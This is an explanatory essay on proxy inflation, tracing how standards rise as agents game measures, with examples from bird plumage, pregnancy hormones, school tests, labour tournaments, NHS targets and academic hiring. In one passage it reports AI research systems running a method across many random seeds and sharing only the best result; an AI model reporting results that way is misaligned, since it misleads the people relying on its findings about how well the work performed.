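# Proxy inflation: how standards of measurement rise as agents learn to score well

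## What proxy inflation is

Proxy inflation occurs when scores and the standard for earning a reward rise together because those being scored keep finding ways to score higher. Biologists have described it in animal displays, and education researchers have described it in grades and school tests. Something similar happens with AI benchmarks, the shared problem sets developers use to compare their models. In each case, the reward depends on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to measure directly.

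School testing is a familiar example. A government wants children to learn but cannot observe learning directly, so it sets standardized tests and rewards the schools whose pupils score above a certain mark. The government is the *evaluator*, and learning is the *goal*, which the evaluator wants but cannot observe directly. The test score is the *proxy*, the observable score or trait that stands in for the goal. The evaluator uses the proxy to reward or select *agents*, in this case schools and teachers. The mark they have to reach is the *bar*.

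This vocabulary comes, with small changes, from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024; online June 2023), which calls the evaluator a "regulator". An agent in this sense need not have intentions or be conscious. A peacock or an embryo counts if it has more than one way of producing the proxy and the evaluator's feedback can favour one way over another. Evaluators need not be conscious either. A peahen that prefers long tails acts as if she wanted healthy offspring, whether or not she has that goal in mind.

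John and colleagues think evaluators can rarely skip the proxy and reward the goal itself. Many goals are too diffuse to observe, nobody can foresee every consequence of an agent's behaviour, and choosing consistently among many candidates requires ranking them, which pushes evaluators towards a single number.

### When a proxy comes under pressure

John and colleagues expect pressure on a proxy when rewards or selection depend on it and some ways of raising it serve the goal less than others, or not at all.

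Teaching fractions well raises both learning and test scores. Drilling students on the test's exact question format may raise only scores, while teaching an untested subject well raises only learning. The government rewards high scores to encourage good teaching, but it rewards scores gained through drilling just as much. John and colleagues add that methods that raise only the proxy often seem to require fewer resources. Effort therefore shifts towards those methods, sometimes at the expense of work the test doesn't measure, and it shifts more when the stakes are higher.

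In Hanoi in 1902, French colonial officials, afraid of plague, paid for dead rats and later for rat tails, at one cent each. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Soon people noticed live rats without tails in the city, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the bounty. *Tokenmaxxing is just the latest example of a decades-old organizational trap* (Lopopolo, 2026) discusses a recent office version at Meta, where leaderboards count AI tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. An engineer can raise the count by running AI software in pointless loops.

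The education researcher Daniel Koretz has argued for years that even well-chosen measures are vulnerable. In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, Koretz (2005) held that matching a test to the curriculum is not enough to protect it from inflation. The reason, set out in Education Week (2008), is that any achievement test is a small sample from a large domain, much as a poll is a small sample of voters. The sample can represent the domain fairly well when little is at stake, but when the stakes are high, teachers concentrate on the sampled content and neglect the rest. Scores then overstate what pupils know of the domain, even if every question is fair. The second condition therefore holds for almost any test of practical length.

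John and colleagues also conjecture, more generally, that the more complex a system is, the less likely it is that raising the proxy will also serve the goal. They acknowledge that no one has yet tested this rigorously.

### Raising the bar to match

This kind of pressure can make a scheme collapse, as it did in Hanoi. Some proxies hardly move because a physical link to the goal makes them hard to fake. Others inflate: agents find a new way to produce the proxy, and the evaluator immediately requires more of it. John and colleagues regard inflation as the natural result wherever an agent's reward depends on its standing relative to others.

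*Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* (McCoy and Haig, 2020) gives a simple example. Female birds judge males by the redness of their feathers. The red comes from carotenoids, pigments that the bird has to metabolize, so biologists often treat redness as an honest sign of good metabolic function. If some males evolve feather structures that make them look 25% redder, females can make the signal honest again by raising their standard by 25%.

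This works only under an assumption, which a few invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose females used to accept any male with a redness of 100 or more.

| Redness from pigment | Has the feather structure? | Redness on display | Clears a bar of 100 | Clears a bar of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | no | 80 | no | no |
| 80 | yes | 100 | yes | no |
| 100 | no | 100 | yes | no |
| 100 | yes | 125 | yes | yes |
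| 125 | no | 125 | yes | yes |

While only some males have the structure, neither bar sorts them correctly by pigment. A bar of 100 lets in an enhanced male with 80 units of pigment. A bar of 125 excludes him, but it also rejects a plain male with 100 units while accepting an enhanced male with the same amount. Once every male has the structure, every score is 1.25 times as high, so the order is unchanged and a bar of 125 picks the same males that a bar of 100 used to pick. The signal is then as informative as before, and the males are no healthier. Until the bar is raised, however, weaker males get through.

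McCoy and Haig describe another such spread, in scent marking. Small dogs cock their legs at a higher angle than large dogs, and undersized male dwarf mongooses leave scent marks higher than their size would suggest, often by doing a handstand. McCoy and Haig argue that once tricks like these have spread through a population, the height of a mark again indicates the size of the animal.

The 25% in the bird story is made up, but the mechanism is real. John and colleagues report that some male birds have evolved structures that make their feathers look more colourful without extra pigment. The matching rise in female standards is hard to show. McCoy and Haig say this would take evidence on the costs of a trait, the fitness of honest signallers and the trait's evolutionary history, all of which is difficult to get for mate choice.

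### Inflated scores and failed proxies

*Score inflation* is the part of a rise in scores that does not reflect progress toward the goal. In the bird example, the whole 25% rise is score inflation because the males' metabolism has not changed. Proxy inflation is the larger process in which the standard rises along with the scores.

Score inflation and rising standards can each occur without the other. If a school test keeps the same pass mark for a decade while teachers get better at drilling, scores inflate and a pass comes to mean less. If university applicants really do learn more each year and the university keeps raising its entry mark in response, there may be no score inflation.

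Inflation does not always amount to failure, and writers disagree about what counts as failure. John and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any divergence between proxy and goal, which would make most score inflation a partial failure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses a stricter definition, under which a proxy fails if pursuing it eventually makes things worse in terms of what the evaluator cares about.

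One of Neth's toy examples shows how far scores can inflate without the true value falling. Let the true value of a situation be x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y be no more than 20. Happiness is easy to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Whoever maximizes x ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If they started with three units of each, the true value falls from 6 to 4.25, and the proxy has failed. If they started with two units of each, the proxy rises from 2 to 4.25, while the true value rises only from 4 to 4.25. Most of the proxy's rise in this second case is score inflation, but the evaluator still ends up slightly better off.

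The stricter sense is more useful for distinguishing the terms. A proxy fails outright when raising it, or selecting by it, no longer gets the evaluator more of the goal.

In their reply to critics, John and colleagues distinguish open failure, in which the proxy was poor for reasons unrelated to anyone's pursuit of it, from closed failure, in which pursuing the proxy makes it worse. Relying more heavily on the proxy may help in an open case but tends to aggravate a closed one. Proxy inflation is a closed failure, since the agents' own search for higher scores drives it.

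### What Goodhart's law leaves out

Goodhart's law states that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart made the narrower claim that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control (reproduced in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). Keith Hoskin named the law in a 1996 essay on accountability, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the popular wording in a 1997 critique of auditing in universities. The psychologist Donald Campbell had meanwhile reached a similar conclusion about social indicators, which he expected to attract more corruption the more decisions depended on them.

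None of these formulations covers what the evaluator does next. In proxy inflation, the evaluator raises the standard. Redness is a target throughout the bird example, and if females had kept their old standard, it would have become a worse measure, as the law predicts. Because they raised their standard, redness was as good a measure as ever once the structure had spread.

Raising the bar also widens the expected gap between score and goal, even when no agent exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant model an evaluator who accepts every case in which the measure M reaches some threshold, where M is the goal G plus random noise. Cases with a very high M tend to have both a high G and a lot of lucky noise. Suppose that G and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Agents who score 10 points above average are then, on average, 5 points above average in the goal, and those who score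 20 points above are only 10 above. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law and consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. They distinguish it from cases where extreme scores lie outside the range in which the measure used to work, where the evaluator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, or where agents with other aims break that link.

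### Why an average score goes up

An average score may rise because the agents really improved or because they put effort into the proxy alone, as with Koretz's teachers. Two other explanations have less to do with preparation.

Selective reporting raises average scores by leaving out the weakest results. According to research that McCoy and Haig summarize, teachers in Chicago steered poorly performing students away from the subjects that counted towards their school's rating. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists the same practice among AI systems that carry out research. They privately ran a method many times with different random seeds (the starting values that make each run come out slightly differently) and shared only the best finding. The more attempts they choose from, the more likely it is that the winner's score overstates its quality. The pool of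 test takers can also change without manipulation. RAND's *The Use and Misuse of Test Scores in Reform Debate* relays Koretz's warning that demographic changes among test takers, as well as inflation from accountability schemes, make it unwise to take score trends at face value.

The last explanation is that scoring becomes more lenient, so the same work gets higher marks. In a commentary published alongside the paper by John and colleagues, Haig describes how this happens in universities. Administrators judge lecturers by student evaluations, which depend on the grades lecturers give, so lecturers and students end up trading good grades for good reviews. AI models that grade other models' work can be lenient in a different way, by giving credit for fluent writing when the task went wrong. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes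 measuring this leniency directly with the false-pass rate, which reflects how often a judge passes failed work.

Only real improvement advances the goal. Any increase in scores from the other three sources is score inflation. Lenient scoring is unusual among them because it doesn't require agents to find a new way of producing the proxy. The nominal standard can stay the same and still become easier to meet. In ordinary speech, people tend to use "grade inflation" for all of this without distinguishing the sources.

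### From the treadmill to inflation

The idea is older than its current name. McCoy and Haig credit biologists going back decades with the idea that signallers and receivers might push each other towards ever larger displays. In 1999, Amotz and Avishag Zahavi described an "inflation hypothesis", in which a signal becomes easier to produce over time, inflates, and is replaced by another. On the social side, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) simulated 100 competing agents. Each agent chose how hard to work but not its leaning towards the proxy or the goal, which shaped what its effort produced. Some goal-minded agents did better than proxy-minded rivals on the goal but no better on the proxy, so they gained no competitive advantage from the difference.

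McCoy and Haig introduced the term "proxy treadmill" in 2020 for the process in which signals become exaggerated because evaluators keep modifying or replacing the proxies that agents have learned to inflate. Their main example was human pregnancy, in which embryos secrete enormous amounts of one hormone and mothers have come to require that much. McCoy later worked with John, Caldwell and Braganza to extend the idea to schools, firms and academia. In both papers, the treadmill is marked by instability, escalation and elaboration.

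Instability means that the system does not settle, because agents never stop searching for new ways to raise the proxy and any change in the proxy opens new ones. Escalation is growth in quantity, where agents produce more of the same proxy and the evaluator demands more of it, as with test scores or publication counts. This is proxy inflation in the strict sense, and John and colleagues use the words "inflation" and "escalation" almost interchangeably. Elaboration is a change in kind. Instead of raising their bar for redness, the female birds in the example could have started judging males by the vigour of their dancing as well. Universities do much the same when they look at extracurricular activities because so many applicants have top grades.

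Proxies tend to accumulate because evaluators often add a new one without dropping the old one. A female who stopped caring about redness would have sons whom other females reject, so the preference can persist after redness stops being informative. McCoy and Haig see a parallel in Princeton University, which tried to hold down grades from 2004 and gave up in 2014 after no peer institution followed.

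## How competition pushes the bar up

### One turn of the cycle

A bar can rise while nobody improves. In an invented example, a foundation has money for 20 scholarships and ranks applicants by an entrance test. Each year, without special preparation, fifteen applicants would score 80 or more, five would score 71, five would score 68, and everyone else would score less. In the first year, nobody prepares. The foundation sets its bar at 70, and the top 20 applicants clear it.

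In the second year, the applicants at 68 pay for coaching in the test's question format. The coaching teaches nothing else, but it adds 5 points to their scores, bringing them to 73. That puts 25 people above the old bar, more than the foundation can pay for, so it raises the bar to 73. The applicants at 71 lose their scholarships to people who know less. In the third year, the applicants at 71 buy the same coaching and score 76. The foundation raises the bar to 76 and again chooses the kind of applicants it chose in the first year.

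The bar has risen 6 points in two years, but the winners are no better than before. Ten applicants a year now pay for coaching, and five of them gain nothing from it. The fifteen strongest applicants never needed coaching, because the pressure to raise scores falls on people close to the bar.

The foundation raised the bar because too many people cleared it, so it didn't have to know about the coaching. An evaluator without a fixed number of places might raise the bar for another reason, such as disappointment with recent winners. In both cases, a trick that gave some agents an advantage becomes something others need to keep their place.

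The example also never reaches a stable outcome. By the third year, coaching does nothing for the applicants at 68, so they might as well stop paying for it. Then the applicants at 71 can stop too, and once they do, coaching becomes worthwhile again for the applicants at 68. This cycle occurs because the example assumes that everyone's score is perfectly predictable. If luck also affects scores, the contest can settle, though not at a point the applicants would like.

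### A contest between two agents

The standard model of such a contest comes from labour economics. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) considered two workers who each invest in skill and then produce an output that depends on skill and luck. Whoever produces more gets the larger of two fixed prizes, however narrow the margin. They used the model to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not. The president's salary is a prize that motivates everyone lower down.

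In this model, the investment is useful. When firms compete for workers and the workers don't mind risk, the contest leads to the same efficient amount of investment as paying each worker by output. The result changes if the agents can raise only their scores.

Suppose two agents compete for a prize *W*. Each agent's score is its gaming effort *g* plus luck, and the agent with the higher score wins the whole prize. Adding *g* points lowers an agent's payoff by c·g²/2, so each further point lowers it by more than the one before.

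Let *h* be the probability density of the difference between the two agents' luck. When both have gamed equally, one extra point raises an agent's chance of winning by about h(0). That point is therefore worth W·h(0), and it costs about c·g. Each agent keeps adding points until the benefit of another one no longer exceeds its cost:

g = W·h(0)/c

Suppose the prize is 100, c is 1, and the difference in luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Then h(0) is about 0.04, so an extra point raises the chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. Each agent adds about 4 points, at a cost of about 8, and still has an even chance of the prize. The table compares this with what happens if one or both hold back.

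| Who adds 4 points | A's chance of winning | A's expected prize minus cost | B's expected prize minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Only A | 66% | 58 | 34 |
| Both | 50% | 42 | 42 |

Whatever B does, A does better by gaming, and the same holds for B. Yet both would be better off if neither did it.

Both agents do worse when gaming gets cheaper. If c falls to 0.5, each adds about 8 points at a cost of about 16, and can expect 34 instead of 42. A given number of points costs half as much as before, but the agents add so many more that their total cost doubles. Still, if only A has the cheaper method, A can expect about 51 and B about 29, so A has a good reason to look for it and B has a good reason to copy it. Once B has copied it, both can expect only 34.

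The formula has limits. With c at 0.1, it implies that each agent would spend about 80 for an even chance at a prize of 100, and anyone would do better by not gaming at all. Lazear and Rosen point out that such a contest has a stable solution only if luck matters enough, which is why the scholarship example never settled. More luck also means less gaming. If the standard deviation were 20 instead of 10, each agent would add only about 2 points and spend about 2 to do so, but the score would pick out the better agent less reliably.

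The incentive exists even without a rival. Lazear and Rosen note that trying to beat a fixed standard has the same incentive effects as trying to beat another player. Suppose the prize is still 100, the cost is still c = 1 and luck still has a standard deviation of 10, but the agent now has to clear a fixed bar, which it would clear half the time without gaming. The agent adds a little under 4 points, clears the bar about 65% of the time, and can expect about 58 after costs. That is more than the 50 it could expect without gaming, but the advantage lasts only while the bar stays where it is. If the evaluator raises the bar by 4 points, the agent's chance goes back to 50% and its expected gain drops to 42, as in the contest.

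When an evaluator revises a bar once a year, agents who learn to game the measure early can benefit until the next revision. Competition removes this delay, because the bar in a contest is the rival's score, which rises as soon as the rival learns to game the measure.

### When the evaluator knows about the gaming

In a model by the economist Bengt Holmström, agents may have to inflate their scores even when the evaluator knows exactly how much they inflate them. Economists call this signal jamming. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in the model and found that its results stayed qualitatively the same.

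Holmström modeled a manager at the start of a career. Nobody, including the manager, knows how talented the manager is. Employers see only results, which reflect talent, luck and hidden effort, and they base future pay on the talent they infer. In the original model, the hidden effort is real work that benefits the employer. If the hidden effort is gaming instead, the same reasoning explains why inflation can persist even when everyone can see it.

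Suppose talent averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and luck also has a standard deviation of 10. Since talent and luck vary equally, employers adjust their estimate of a manager's talent by half a point for every point the score differs from what they expected. Each point of estimated talent is worth 8 in pay, and gaming costs g²/2 as before. An extra point of gaming therefore raises a manager's pay by 4, so managers add points until the next one would also cost 4. Every manager adds 4 points, at a total cost of 8.

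Employers can work this out too. They subtract 4 points from every score before judging it, and their estimates are exactly as accurate as if nobody had gamed the scores.

A manager who refuses to game the score ends up worse off, because employers cannot see the refusal. They see a score 4 points lower, subtract the usual 4 for gaming, and rate the manager 2 points lower than they otherwise would. The manager saves 8 in gaming costs but loses 16 in pay. Claiming to be honest doesn't help much, since managers who game the score can claim the same.

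In Holmström's model, the pressure is strongest early on, when employers know little and each result changes their estimate of talent a lot. It weakens as a record builds up, at least if talent stays the same. Subtracting the expected gaming from scores works cleanly only if everyone games equally, because the score becomes a less accurate measure of talent when some agents are better at gaming.

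In this model, the bar is the amount employers subtract from a score to correct for gaming. When gaming gets easier, agents inflate their scores more, employers subtract more, and a given score counts for less. Employers already correct for this inflation, so telling them about it would not end it.

### Who pays when the threshold goes up

Many evaluators accept or reject agents according to a rule, rather than ranking them or estimating their talent. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a two-player game. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting people. "Contestant" sees the rule and may change the features that Jury looks at, but every change has a cost. Jury wants to classify Contestant by the original features. Contestant wants to be accepted, and makes a change only if it costs less than acceptance is worth.

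One example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home. Studies have found that children from homes with more books tend to do better at school. But books are cheap, and once parents know the rule, they can buy many that nobody will read.

The school can respond by setting a higher bar. Suppose a place is worth $200 to every family, books cost $2 each, and the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books. A family will buy at most 99 books, because 100 would cost as much as the place is worth. If the school demands 200 books, a family that started with 101 will buy the 99 it needs, but a family that started with 100 won't try, so the school gets exactly the pupils it wanted.

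Families still buy books to get in, even though this no longer fools the school. The family with 101 books spends $198 on books it has no use for, and a family with 150 spends $100. Under the old bar, both would have got in without buying any.

Hardt and colleagues showed that an evaluator can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule of this kind when costs have a simple structure, as with the books, where going from 50 to 100 costs just the price of the extra 50. Finding such a rule can be computationally intractable for costs in general. They also tried the approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of what it would cost a spammer to alter a message. Their method classified more accurately than a standard one even when there was little gaming, and even when the cost model was substantially wrong.

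Evaluators are concerned with accuracy, but a stricter rule also affects the people who deserve to pass. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted. In the school example, this is the average amount that families with more than 100 books would have to spend.

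They then proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, the evaluator cannot gain accuracy against gaming without adding to this burden. If the evaluator starts from the bar that would be best if nobody gamed and raises it, accuracy improves at first because fewer unqualified people find it worthwhile to reach the bar, but the burden on qualified people also grows. Beyond the point of greatest accuracy, a higher bar shuts out qualified people, so the evaluator and the applicants both lose. The sensible choices therefore lie between the starting bar and the most accurate one, and within that range the most accurate bar is the worst for qualified applicants.

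The burden may also be unequal. Some groups need more effort or money to make the same change, as when a wealthy person buys followers on social media while others have to attract them. If group B needs twice as much per point as group A and both have the same spread of scores, B's burden is always twice A's, and the gap widens as the bar rises. When the average burden on qualified members rises from 10 to 15 in A, it rises from 20 to 30 in B. Milli and colleagues proved a similar result for groups whose qualified members tend to start with lower scores, under a mild condition on costs.

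Milli and colleagues looked for that second pattern in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Assuming that every point is equally hard to gain, they calculated that the gap in burden would grow as a lender raised its threshold, and would grow faster if points were harder to gain.

The difference in scores was observed, but the rise in the burden depends on an assumed cost. The data don't show borrowers gaming their scores or a lender responding. They make it plausible, though, that a lender that raises its standard to counter gaming would place more of the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers.

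Milli and colleagues also give a reason to raise a bar slowly. People need time to learn how a rule works. Romance authors, for example, used private chat groups to swap advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. An evaluator who immediately sets the strictest useful bar burdens honest people because of gaming that hasn't happened yet. Raising the bar gradually, as the tricks spread, avoids some of that burden. A steadily rising bar may therefore be a sensible policy rather than a sign that the evaluator has lost control.

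### When the bar depends on an agent's own past

In a large field of competitors, no single agent has much influence on the bar it will face later. An agent has more influence when the evaluator has nobody to compare it with, as with the only large hospital in a region or the only factory of a certain kind in a planned economy. The evaluator then tends to start from last year's result and ask for a bit more.

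Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed how an enterprise manager weighs a reward for good results now against the more ambitious targets that follow. Suppose the manager gets $10 for each unit above target, and next year's target equals this year's output. An extra unit earns the manager $10 this year but costs $10 next year by raising the target. The manager has hardly any reason to produce it unless they are impatient or about to leave.

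A gentler rule can still remove most of the reward for extra output. If the target moves only halfway towards the latest output each year, the extra unit still earns $10 now but reduces the bonus by $5 next year, $2.50 the year after, and so on. If the manager values money a year from now at about 9% less than money today, those losses add up to about $8.33 in today's money, which leaves $1.67 of the original $10.

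When an agent's target depends on its past scores, agents who expect a good score to raise the next target hold back. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Scores then tend to understate what agents can do, whereas they tend to overstate it when rivals set the bar. The ratchet effect also discourages some kinds of gaming. For example, a sales manager who books next year's orders early gets a bonus now, but has to meet a higher target next year with fewer orders left to book.

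A firm that installs new machines cannot know at first how much its workers will be able to make with them, so it is reasonable to estimate this from early output. But if workers know that the firm will do so, they have a reason to work slowly while it is watching.

English health care in the early 2000s is a well-known case of government by targets. From 2001 to 2005, the government published annual ratings that gave each NHS trust, an organization that runs hospitals or other services, between zero and three stars, with a few key targets carrying particular weight (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). In a longer study, *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood called the system a combination of targets and terror and compared it with Soviet planning, which also worked well at first. The ratchet affects a hospital much as it did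 a Soviet factory. A manager who cuts waiting times far below this year's target may have to match that figure next year, even if the winter is harder.

It is difficult to say how often managers held back. Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, drew on documents and interviews with senior officials and suggested that all three classic forms of target gaming were present in British public services: the ratchet effect, the lack of any reason for strong performers to stay above a uniform target, and the neglect or distortion of whatever the target leaves out. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out whether gaming occurs, but they cannot show how much shorter waiting times would have been if managers had done their best.

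An experiment offers firmer evidence that the ratchet is real and that competition weakens it. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) studied workers who knew more about their own situation than the firm did and could expect it to respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. The ratchet effect was substantial without competition in the labour market but nearly disappeared with it, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. This makes sense in both cases, because when workers are plentiful, someone who hides ability risks losing the job to someone who doesn't, and when firms have to compete for workers, a firm that punishes good results may lose the people who produced them.

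Comparing agents with each other instead of setting personal targets may well stop them from holding back. But if agents can game the proxy, the comparison also gives them the incentives of the two-agent contest. Which problem is worse depends on how much agents can hide and how easily they can game the proxy.

### Publication counts in academic hiring

Senior academics often complain that young researchers now need far more publications to get a job than they once did. Warren (2019) checked this claim for sociology in *How Much Do You Have to Publish to Get a Job*. He identified all 342 people who started their first assistant professorship in 21 leading American departments between 1991 and 2017, and his research assistants counted what each had published by the time they started.

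Those who started in 1991–93 had an average of 2.5 peer-reviewed articles, compared with 4.8 for those who started in 2015–17. With book chapters and other academic publications included, the average rose from 3.1 to 8.0.

These figures are averages for the people who got the jobs, and no department announced a minimum. Warren treats them as a measure of what departments expect, since few advisers would tell a student to aim below what recent hires have achieved. This is reasonable, although the average can rise without any committee deciding to ask for more.

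Warren tested several explanations for the rise in publications. The share of new professors who had spent at least a year elsewhere after their doctorate, which gave them more time to publish, rose from 15% to 44% over the period. But publication counts also roughly doubled among those who had gone straight into the job. The number of sociology journals about doubled, yet most of the additional articles appeared in journals outside sociology. The growing share of women could not account for the rise, because women did not generally have more publications than men when they were hired.

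Longer author lists seem to explain little of the increase among newly hired sociologists. The average number of authors per article barely moved, from 2.2 to 2.4, and the number of articles with the new professor as first author also roughly doubled. By contrast, earlier research by Fanelli and Larivière, which Warren cites, attributes almost all of the growth in papers per scientist to co-authorship.

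A shortage of jobs was the explanation that held up best. Departments were awarding about 50% more doctorates than in 1991, while the leading departments were hiring about as many people as before. Hiring committees could therefore insist on candidates with more publications. Warren adds that better technology may have made researchers more productive, but he could not measure this directly.

A rough calculation suggests that a larger pool of candidates explains only part of the increase. Suppose that article counts among graduates follow an exponential distribution, in which many graduates have few articles and a few have many, and that departments start out hiring the most published fifth. If the number of graduates then grows by half while the number of jobs stays the same, departments hire only the top two in fifteen, and the average new professor goes from 2.5 articles to about 2.9,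 well short of 4.8. The rest has to come from graduates publishing more or from committees giving publication counts more weight. Competition could cause both, because a graduate who sees rivals with four articles has a good reason to write a fifth. Warren's data cannot separate that response from the effect of faster computers.

Later evidence from other fields is less useful for judging the trend. PsyPost reported that psychology professors had published 14 studies on average by the time top-tier research universities hired them. That figure doesn't show how many they would have needed twenty years earlier, and publishing habits differ too much between fields to compare it with the sociologists' 4.8.

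Warren did not measure the quality of research, so none of this shows that it has fallen. He worries that it might have, because people under pressure to publish have less time to think and to get comments from colleagues. Five articles in 2016 may represent twice as much good work as two and a half in 1992, especially if software now does in seconds what used to take days, or they may be the same amount of work in smaller pieces.

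New professors' articles in the two most prestigious American sociology journals hardly increased, from an average of 0.5 to 0.6, while their articles elsewhere doubled. The additional work may have been less impressive, or the prestigious journals may simply have lacked space for more of it. If those journals publish about as many articles as before, the average could stay flat even if everyone's work improved.

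The clearest sign of score inflation in Warren's data comes from a later career stage. Sociologists newly promoted to associate professor also had more articles than their predecessors, but in their case the average number of authors per article had grown, from 1.8 to 2.6. Their total number of articles roughly doubled, while the number on which they were first author rose by only about half. A co-written article counts once on each author's CV, so counts per person can rise without any more research being published. These figures don't show whether the articles were better or worse than before.

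## When an inflated signal still carries information

If every applicant's test score rises by 10 points, the ranking stays the same. Inflation can distort the ranking when some applicants inflate their scores more than others.

A simple formula measures that damage. Treat each score as the sum of an agent's quality, which the evaluator cares about, and its gaming. Assume for now that the two are unrelated, so good and bad agents game equally on average. If quality has a variance of 1 and gaming has a variance of *v*, the correlation between score and quality is

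r = 1/√(1 + v)

Gaming leaves the covariance of score with quality at 1 but raises the standard deviation of scores to √(1 + v). The average amount of gaming doesn't appear in the formula.

The table gives some values, assuming that quality and gaming both follow bell curves. The last column is in standard deviations above the average agent.

| Variance of gaming | Correlation of score with quality | Chance that the higher scorer of two is better | Average quality of the top-scoring tenth |
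|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 75% | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 61% | 0.58 |

When *v* is 3, gaming accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores. Even so, the higher scorer of two agents is the better one two times out of three, and the top tenth by score is half as far above average in quality as a top tenth picked by a perfect measure.

The same formula gives the correlation as a new trick spreads. If the trick adds 2 points and a tenth of agents have it, the variance of gaming is 0.36 and the correlation is 0.86. The correlation falls to 0.71 when half of them have it, rises to 0.86 at nine tenths, and returns to 1 once everyone has it. By then the average score has risen by 2 points with no lasting loss of information. If agents keep finding new tricks before the old ones finish spreading, the correlation stays below 1.

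Gaming may also depend on quality. When *v* is 1, a correlation of 0.5 between the two raises *r* from 0.71 to 0.87, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.50. McCoy and Haig expect a negative correlation in mate choice, because low-quality males have more to gain by exaggerating. For example, male sea lampreys attract females with a pheromone made in the liver, and small males have disproportionately large livers and produce more of the pheromone.

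A signal can also lose nearly all its value. Male long-tailed dance flies prefer females with swollen abdomens, which would normally indicate developing eggs. But before displaying, females swallow air to inflate pouches on the abdomen, which completely hides how developed their eggs are. In a related species without the pouches, abdomen size still reflects egg development.

### More observers can mean less information

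*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) presents an economic model of score gaming in which agents differ in two hidden traits. An agent's "natural action" is what it would do if nobody drew conclusions from its behaviour, and its gaming ability determines how easily it can push its action above that level. Observers see only the action the agent takes, which depends on both traits. As the stakes rise, or as manipulation gets easier, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

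The correlation formula roughly explains why. If agents earn a fixed reward per point and each extra point takes steadily more effort, doubling the reward makes every agent game twice as much. The gaps between good and bad gamers also double, so *v* quadruples. Starting from *v* = 1, the correlation between score and quality drops from 0.71 to 0.45, while the correlation between score and gaming rises from 0.71 to 0.89.

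The employers in Holmström's model could correct for gaming by subtracting 4 points from every score, but when gaming ability varies, an evaluator can't tell how much to subtract from each person's score.

Frankel and Kartik also found that showing agents' actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. Suppose a bank uses a credit score that borrowers have little reason to manipulate. If landlords and employers start checking the score too, a higher score becomes worth more to borrowers, who put more effort into raising it. The bank's information then gets worse, even though the bank has changed nothing. Marginal Revolution's *The dark side of the internet, in a nutshell?* (2019) quotes this result and the paper's list of applications: credit scoring, school testing and web searching.

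### Hormones in pregnancy

In McCoy and Haig's pregnancy example, mothers and embryos have conflicting interests. A mother who carries an unhealthy embryo for nine months loses the chance to carry a healthier one in that time, so evolution favours mothers whose bodies end unpromising pregnancies early. It also favours embryos that survive this screening, whatever their health. At least 22% of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70%, die in the first month after conception.

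An early pregnancy depends on the hormone progesterone. At first this comes from the corpus luteum, a structure that forms in the ovary from the ruptured follicle. The corpus luteum needs luteinizing hormone (LH) from the mother's pituitary gland, and the amount it needs rises quickly after ovulation. If it gets too little, the woman menstruates about two weeks after ovulating and loses any embryo.

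Human embryos get around this by releasing chorionic gonadotropin (CG), which mimics LH and keeps the corpus luteum working even if the mother's LH runs low. By about the seventh week, the placenta makes enough progesterone for the pregnancy to continue without the corpus luteum.

Human embryos appear to raise the level of CG in their mothers' blood in two ways, by making it faster and by making a version that lasts longer. A single set of human chromosomes contains six copies of the gene for the part of CG that distinguishes it from LH, compared with three in rhesus macaques. LH has a half-life of about 21–25 minutes in the blood, while the figures McCoy and Haig collected for human CG range from 11 to 462 hours. CG lasts longer because its molecule has an extra tail. At a constant rate of production, a hormone's eventual level is proportional to its half-life, so even an increase from 25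 minutes to 11 hours would raise the level about 26-fold.

Nobody watched this contest unfold, and only parts of it rest on direct observation.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Embryos release CG, which keeps the corpus luteum working | Observed |
| CG began as a forgery of the mother's own signal | Conjecture |
| Mothers responded by requiring more hormone, which turned CG into a test of embryo quality | Inferred, with support from comparisons between species |
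| Humans have six gene copies and a long-lasting form of CG | Observed |
| These changes spread because they gave some embryos an unfair advantage | Inferred |
| Mothers raised the required level again | Predicted, and consistent with today's high levels |

The best evidence for the mothers' role comes from comparing species. The required level of LH does not rise steeply in groups of mammals whose embryos make no CG. This links the rise to CG, but it cannot establish which came first. Horses and their relatives evolved a form of CG independently of primates, and it also lasts longer than LH, which a horse's body clears 5.7 times as fast.

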